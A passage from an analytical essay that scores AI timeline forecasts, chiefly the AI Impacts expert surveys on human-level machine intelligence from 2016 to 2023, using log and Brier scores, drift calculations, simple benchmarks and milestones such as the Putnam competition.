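| Public concern about AI | – | too fast |

The AI Digest's participants overestimated some outcomes and underestimated others, so they were not consistently optimistic or pessimistic about AI. They expected 2 per cent of Americans to name computers or technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6 per cent did. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project said that its largest predictive error was also about public attention to AI. AI 2027 predicted revenue of $18 billion for OpenAI at the end of 2025, only slightly below the actual figure of about $20 billion. But AI 2027 came out in April 2025, several months after the AI Digest survey opened, and its revenue forecast covered one company instead of three.

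Predicting test scores became an easier task after 2022, so the table alone doesn't show that forecasters became better at it. On AI questions, the 2022 tournament's participants forecast up to almost three years ahead, while the AI Digest's participants forecast only one year ahead. The AI Digest also recruited mainly through its newsletter and social media, and attracted people who expected rapid progress. Comparing each group's forecasts with trend lines from the date they were issued would help separate better judgement from these differences.

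Accurate forecasts of test scores may be poor guides to what AI does at work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared time horizons estimated from test results with data on real tasks inside OpenAI and Google. At 80 per cent success, the test-based horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The horizons implied by AI 2027 were more than 110 times as long as either company's figure. On this evidence, someone who underestimated METR's horizon in 2026 could still have overestimated how much work AI can do unaided inside a company.

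## The same survey question asked from 2016 to 2026

Tournaments and scenarios mostly test forecasts of the next few years. Surveys of AI researchers cover the more distant arrival of HLMI, and AI Impacts has asked nearly the same question about it several times since 2016. Its 2016 and 2023 rounds are a good test case for all the methods if both results measure the same thing.

| Survey | Who answered | Event | Even chance by |
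|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–2013 | 170 people, 72 of them from an AGI conference | a machine can do most professions at least as well as a typical person | 2040 |
| AI Impacts, May–June 2016 | 352 machine learning researchers | HLMI | 2061 |
| *Forecasting AI Progress*, 2019 | 296 machine learning researchers | machines do over 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them | 2060 |
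| AI Impacts, June–August 2022 | 738 machine learning researchers | HLMI | 2060 |
| AI Impacts, October 2023 | 2,778 AI researchers | HLMI | 2047 |
| LEAP, April–May 2026 | AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and industry leaders | most panellists agree before 2100 that AGI exists | 2050, if it happens |

AI Impacts ran a later round of the survey in 2024. Grace (2025) described the results as "coming soon" in *FAQ*, but the AI Impacts blog still listed none in May 2026.

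### Four dates from one survey

Writers quote the 2016 result as 2056, 2057, 2058 or 2061, and all four dates come from the same answers.

- 2056 is the median answer of the respondents who named dates, which was 40 years.
- 2057 is meant to be the same figure. Both *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* and AI Impacts give it in their text, although the 40 years in AI Impacts' own table leads to 2056.
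- 2058 comes from *Forecasting AI Progress*, which fitted a curve to each person's answers and took the median of the curves' parameters.
- 2061 comes from averaging the fitted curves of all respondents, including those who gave probabilities instead of dates. The average curve reaches 50 per cent after 45 years.

Averaging changes the early part of a forecast even more than the middle. Among respondents who named dates, the median date for a 10 per cent chance of HLMI was about 2031, but the average curve reached 10 per cent in 2025. A minority who expect HLMI very soon can cause this gap. If one respondent in ten is certain that HLMI will arrive by 2025 and the rest rule it out before 2040, the average curve reaches 10 per cent in 2025, while the median respondent's 10 per cent date is after 2040.

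The right figure to compare with later rounds is 2061, because AI Impacts calculated its 2022 and 2023 results in the same way. Comparing 2056 with 2047 understates the change by five years. AI Impacts first published the 2022 result as 2059, then revised it to 2060 after small changes to its code and data cleaning. The method of combining answers matters more for other questions. For example, the 2016 respondents' date for AI writing a best-seller is 2049 when AI Impacts averages the curves and 2059 in the 2019 reanalysis.

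### Changed definitions and changed respondents

Müller and Bostrom's respondents gave a date 21 years earlier than the 2016 respondents did, but for an easier milestone. AI Impacts based its definition on Müller and Bostrom's and deliberately made it stricter by requiring machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people.

The two surveys also reached different people. Walsh (2017), in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, notes that only 29 of the 170 respondents were among the 100 most cited authors in AI. The 72 people from the AGI conference were the most willing to reply and typically gave earlier dates than the others. Walsh asked a broad range of experts almost the same question as AI Impacts, and the median answer was 2061 among AI researchers and 2065 among roboticists. The 2016 date therefore doesn't seem specific to machine learning researchers,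 and the rise from 2040 to 2061 is poor evidence that experts had become more pessimistic.

The 2019 survey changed the definition again. Its date of 2060 is close to the 2058 that the same method gives for 2016, but because the 2019 event was easier, the forecast for HLMI itself could have moved later.

One part of the 2019 survey avoids both problems by repeating the original HLMI question to everyone who had replied in 2016. Among the 49 people whose answers could be matched, the combined date moved from 2062 to 2076 in a little over three years. If those people thought the yearly risk was constant or rising, passive drift explains at most about three of the 14 years. The change was not statistically significant, and fewer than a quarter of the original respondents replied. Still, this is the only HLMI comparison in the series that keeps both the question and the people the same, and its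 date moved in the opposite direction to those in the later surveys.

AI Impacts asked almost identical questions in its three rounds, but in 2023 it surveyed authors from six conferences and journals instead of two. This seems to have made little difference. In Grace's comparison, the HLMI dates from the original two conferences and the four new venues differed by about three months.

A change in where respondents came from could matter more. In 2016, respondents whose first degree was from Asia expected HLMI 44 years earlier than those whose first degree was from North America. Among respondents whose region AI Impacts recorded, the share who had studied in Asia rose from about 33 per cent in 2016 to 39 per cent in 2023. Even if this increase came entirely from Asian graduates replacing North American ones, it would explain only about 2.4 years (0.055 × 44) of the 14-year change.

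### "By which year?" and "how likely by year X?"

In 2016, respondents who named dates gave HLMI a 50 per cent chance within 40 years. Those who gave probabilities said 1 per cent within 10 years, 10 per cent within 20 and 30 per cent within 40. (AI Impacts had meant to ask about 50 years and typed 40 by mistake, then kept the mistake in later rounds so that the results would stay comparable.)

Respondents in 2019 also gave much shorter timelines when they named dates than when they gave probabilities. The gap remained in 2023, when the combined forecast reached a 50 per cent chance after 17 years for people who named dates and after 34 years for people who gave probabilities. This 17-year difference is larger than the whole change between the 2022 and 2023 surveys.

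Nobody knows which wording produces better forecasts, but surveys from different years can still be compared because AI Impacts always gives each wording to half the respondents and weights the halves equally. Comparing one wording in one year with the other wording in another can hide a large change. The 2016 respondents who named dates gave 2056, and the 2023 respondents who gave probabilities put the chance at 50 per cent in 2057. Comparing only those two figures would suggest that forecasts had barely changed in seven years.

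The gap is even larger when AI Impacts asks about occupations instead of tasks. In each of the three surveys, it asked a smaller group when machines would be able to do every job better and more cheaply than people. The dates were 2138, 2164 and 2116, each more than 60 years later than the same survey's date for HLMI, although a machine that can do every task should be able to do every job. Those respondents had first considered particular occupations, such as surgeon and truck driver, and this may have made full automation seem harder.

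### Why the 2026 date does not continue the series

The LEAP median of 2050 can't be compared directly with 2047 because it comes from a different question. The Forecasting Research Institute's panellists gave that date on the assumption that most of them would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Including the 20 per cent chance that they won't moves the median to around 2057.

Because a majority of the panel decides how the question resolves, panellists are predicting one another's opinions as well as AI's abilities. If experts are slow to accept that AGI has arrived, the correct answer will be later than the date it arrived.

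The definition is also easier to meet than HLMI in most respects. It covers only occupations that are mainly non-physical, AI has to outdo strong professionals on just 90 per cent of their useful tasks, and the AI may cost up to five times as much as human labour. It is harder in one respect, because the system has to be on sale, whereas AI Impacts tells respondents to think about feasibility and not adoption. AI Impacts also tells them to assume that science continues without major disruption, which should make their forecast dates earlier.

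We therefore can't tell from these surveys whether experts' timelines became longer or shorter between 2023 and 2026. The comparable figures are AI Impacts' dates of 2061, 2060 and 2047.

### Inputs for comparing 2016 with 2023

To score the forecasts, we need a probability for every year. Grace gives two points on each average curve: 10 per cent by 2025 and 50 per cent by 2061 for the 2016 survey, and 10 per cent by 2027 and 50 per cent by 2047 for the 2023 survey. A Weibull curve, a standard shape in survival analysis, can pass through both points. Its survival probability after t years is

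S(t) = exp(−(t/λ)ᵏ)

where λ sets the timescale and k determines whether the yearly risk rises or falls. For 2016, λ is 61.5 and k is 1.17. For 2023, λ is 34.0 and k is 1.05. Both values of k are slightly above 1, so the yearly risk rises slowly.

These calculations use whole years, with seven between the surveys and three from 2023 to the scoring date at the end of 2026. They assume HLMI will not have arrived by then.

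| | 2016 survey | 2023 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of HLMI by 2023 | 7.6% | – |
| Chance of HLMI by 2026 | 11.2% | 7.5% |
| Chance by 2026, given none by 2023 | 4.0% | 7.5% |

### Scores while HLMI has not arrived

When each forecast is scored from its issue date to 2026, the 2016 forecast has a log score of −0.119 and the 2023 forecast has −0.078. The 2023 forecast scores higher because it covers seven fewer years. Over the shared window from 2023 to 2026, the 2016 forecast has −0.041 and the 2023 forecast has −0.078, so the 2016 forecast scores higher by 0.037.

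This lead does not depend much on the shape of the curve: it is 0.041 if straight lines join the published points and 0.040 if the yearly risk is constant. It also holds for both wordings of the question. Among people who named dates, the 2016 median of 40 years scores −0.052 and the 2023 figure of 17 years scores −0.122, assuming constant yearly risk. Among people who gave probabilities, the 2016 median was 1 per cent for the whole decade, which scores −0.010 at worst, compared with −0.061 for 2023.

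But the lead is tiny. The probability of three years without HLMI was only about 4 per cent higher in the 2016 forecast than in the 2023 forecast. If HLMI arrived in 2030, the 2023 forecast would instead lead by 0.57. On these curves, it would lead for any arrival before about 2063.

Time-weighted scores add nothing here. Both forecasts stood unchanged throughout the shared window, so any weights apply equally to both. A judge who insisted on scoring the whole decade would have to fill seven missing years for the 2023 respondents. If each missing year counts as a 50 per cent forecast, their average Brier score for "HLMI by the end of 2026" is

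(7 × 0.25 + 3 × 0.0056) / 10 = 0.177

The 2016 respondents score 0.013. This enormous gap reflects only the fact that AI Impacts had not yet asked the 2023 respondents anything.

### What would have changed without news

With a constant yearly risk, passive drift alone would have moved the 2016 median from 2056 to 2063 by 2023. The same calculation would have moved the 45-year combined forecast to 2068, or to 2065 with the Weibull curve. The 2023 respondents gave 2047, which is 18 to 21 years earlier than drift would have produced from the combined forecast. The published figures differ by only 14 years.

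The 2022 survey helps to show when the change happened. In this table, each drift date comes from the previous survey's Weibull curve.

| Survey | 10% date expected from drift | 10% date given | 50% date expected from drift | 50% date given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2030 | 2029 | 2065 | 2060 |
| 2023 | 2030 | 2027 | 2061 | 2047 |

Drift also explains why the 10 per cent date became later between 2016 and 2023, moving from 2025 to 2027, even though the 50 per cent date became earlier. The 10 per cent date moved because most of the years in which the 2016 respondents had placed their first 10 per cent of probability had passed, not because respondents had become more doubtful about an early arrival. In 2022, the new 10 per cent date was within a year of what drift alone would give.

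Nearly all the rest of the change came in the 14 months between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, when OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4. The 13-year jump is less dramatic when measured at a fixed date. The chance of HLMI by 2047 rose from about 35 per cent on the 2022 curve to 50 per cent on the 2023 curve.

The forecasts for narrow tasks barely moved, which is harder to explain. Across the 32 tasks in both rounds, the expected date moved only one year earlier on average, and for 11 of them it moved later. Among people who named dates, the average wait for HLMI, excluding extreme answers, fell by 12.5 years. The average wait for AI to prove publishable theorems did not change. If news about AI's abilities had caused the whole shift in HLMI forecasts, we would expect the task forecasts to have moved more. Some of the shift may reflect a changed impression of AI in general after a year of open letters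 and government hearings.

These results don't show which group forecast better. Different people answered in each round, so we can't say that anyone updated too much or too little.

### Milestones in both surveys

AI Impacts asked about the same 32 tasks in 2016 and 2023, but only a few of them can help us compare the two groups of respondents. AI had already completed about 11 of the tasks by the 2023 survey. The gamma curves that AI Impacts fits to people's answers begin on the survey date, so the 2023 forecasts for those tasks are bound to be too late.

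Of the remaining 21 tasks, AI has since achieved two, three are in dispute and 16 are still open. Grace gives exact dates from the 2023 survey in the text only for tasks that respondents expected to take more than ten years, so we know only that they expected the others by 2033.

| Task | Even chance, 2016 survey | Even chance, 2023 survey | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putnam mathematics competition | 2050 | by 2033 | met December 2025 |
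| 5 km race | 2028 | by 2033 | met April 2026 |
| Proving publishable theorems | 2059 | 2045 | disputed |
| Working out the physics of a virtual world | 2031 | 2035 | open |

These dates come from the average curves, so they differ slightly from the median answers of people who named dates. The same shared-window method works for tasks such as winning the Putnam. If AI had not won by 2023 and the yearly chance of a first win is constant, the 2016 forecast gives a 6 per cent chance of a win by 2026, which scores −2.82. A median of ten years in 2023 gives 19 per cent and scores −1.67, and any earlier median scores better. The 2023 forecast therefore leads by at least 1.15, about 30 times the 2016 forecast's lead on HLMI.

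For the race, the 2016 forecast scores −1.82 and the 2023 forecast scores at least −1.67. This difference is too small to trust, because a curve that peaked around 2028 could reverse the order. The 2023 forecast leads by 0.66 if theorem proving counts as met, and the 2016 forecast leads by 0.05 if it doesn't.

This favours the 2023 respondents, but the sample is lopsided because both clear results are successes, which help whichever group expected a task sooner. The 2023 respondents were also far from accurate in absolute terms. They gave AI an even chance of solving a long-standing problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems, by 2050. Three years after the survey, OpenAI released its model's 372 results on open problems, at least three of which Leech and colleagues consider worthy of a Fields Medal. The survey question supplied a list of problems, so it avoids the dispute over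 whether AI can generate its own theorems. AI Impacts did not ask this question in 2016, so it can't be part of the comparison.

### Skill against simple benchmarks

Laplace's rule of succession, counting from 1956, is a benchmark that anyone could have calculated at either date. In 2016 it gave a 14.1 per cent chance over the next ten years, and in 2023 it gave a 4.2 per cent chance (3/71) over the next three.

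On the Brier score, the 2016 forecast has a skill score of 1 − 0.0126/0.0198 = 0.36, and the 2023 forecast has a skill score of 1 − 0.0056/0.0018 = −2.1. The 2023 skill score is so far below zero only because the benchmark's Brier score is close to zero, and the forecast's Brier score was about 0.004 worse than the benchmark's. Differences in log score are easier to interpret.

| Benchmark | 2016 forecast's lead | 2023 forecast's lead |
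|---|---|---|
| Laplace's rule, from each issue date to 2026 | +0.033 | −0.035 |
| Laplace's rule, 2023 to 2026 only | +0.003 | −0.035 |
| Previous survey, from each issue date to 2026 | +0.056 | −0.033 |

Over the shared window, the 2016 respondents did almost exactly as well as Laplace's rule. Subtracting the rule's score from each forecast's score leaves the gap between the two forecasts unchanged, because the rule uses only elapsed time and its 2016 version, given seven years without the event, is identical to its 2023 version. The subtraction therefore can't remove the advantage or disadvantage of having seen ChatGPT.

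The previous survey is a more informed benchmark. The 2023 survey can be compared with the 2022 round, conditioned on no HLMI by 2023, and the 2016 survey with Müller and Bostrom's, which had median answers of a 10 per cent chance by 2022 and 50 per cent by 2040. Interpolating linearly between those points gives a 16 per cent chance for the decade after 2016, given that the event had not happened before then. On this test, the 2016 respondents score better than Müller and Bostrom's, while the 2023 respondents score worse than those of 2022. But Müller and Bostrom asked about an easier milestone than HLMI, so respondents who expected it sooner were not necessarily worse forecasters.

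### The results side by side

A dash means that no figure applies, and a question mark means that the published data are not enough.

| Method | 2016 survey | 2023 survey | Ahead | Why |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log score from issue date to 2026 | −0.119 | −0.078 | 2023 | fewer years to predict |
| Log score, 2023 to 2026 only | −0.041 | −0.078 | 2016 | no HLMI yet |
| Average Brier score, 2016 to 2026 | 0.013 | 0.177 | 2016 | seven missing years for the 2023 survey |
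| Passive drift | – | – | neither | measures change, not accuracy |
| Putnam competition, log score | −2.82 | −1.67 or better | 2023 | AI succeeded early |
| All shared tasks | ? | ? | ? | 2023 dates and current rulings missing |
| Lead over Laplace's rule, 2023 to 2026 | +0.003 | −0.035 | 2016 | no HLMI yet |
| Lead over previous survey | +0.056 | −0.033 | 2016 | no HLMI yet; definitions differ |
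| Lead over a benchmark that used AI news | ? | ? | ? | no such benchmark on record |
| Ability, adjusted for difficulty | ? | ? | ? | no known respondents in common |

The 2016 survey is ahead in four rows, but the results are not all independent. Three of them (the shared-window result and both benchmark results) depend on HLMI not having arrived, and would reverse if it arrived in the next few years. The fourth is an artefact of the missing years.

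The HLMI and Putnam scores favor different groups. The group that expected slower progress scores better on HLMI because machines have not reached it yet, while the group that expected faster progress scores better on the Putnam because AI has already met that milestone. The Putnam result is the stronger evidence about forecasts of AI in mathematics. It is much weaker evidence about forecasts of HLMI, which also requires machines to fold laundry and fit electrical wiring.

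The 2023 respondents may have forecast the Putnam more accurately than the 2016 respondents because they had seen GPT-4, rather than because they had better judgement. To separate the two explanations, we would need to know what a competent person would have predicted in each year, and nobody seems to have recorded a suitable benchmark at either date.

Some of the gaps would be easy to fill. AI Impacts published a reanalysis of the 2023 survey with its code in December 2024, so it should be possible to extract a full curve for each of the 32 tasks. Judges would then have to rule on the 19 disputed and open tasks, using the same reading of "feasible" for both surveys. With the curves and the rulings, we could compare the groups on 21 tasks instead of two.

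Linking the groups of respondents is harder. Some people may have answered in both 2016 and 2023, and if AI Impacts could match their answers, it could estimate how much of the change came from news and how much from a different set of respondents. Otherwise, it could write to the 2016 respondents again, as was done for the 2019 survey. Their new answers would show whether the people whose forecast had moved to 2076 have since reversed that shift, but not what they would have answered in 2023.
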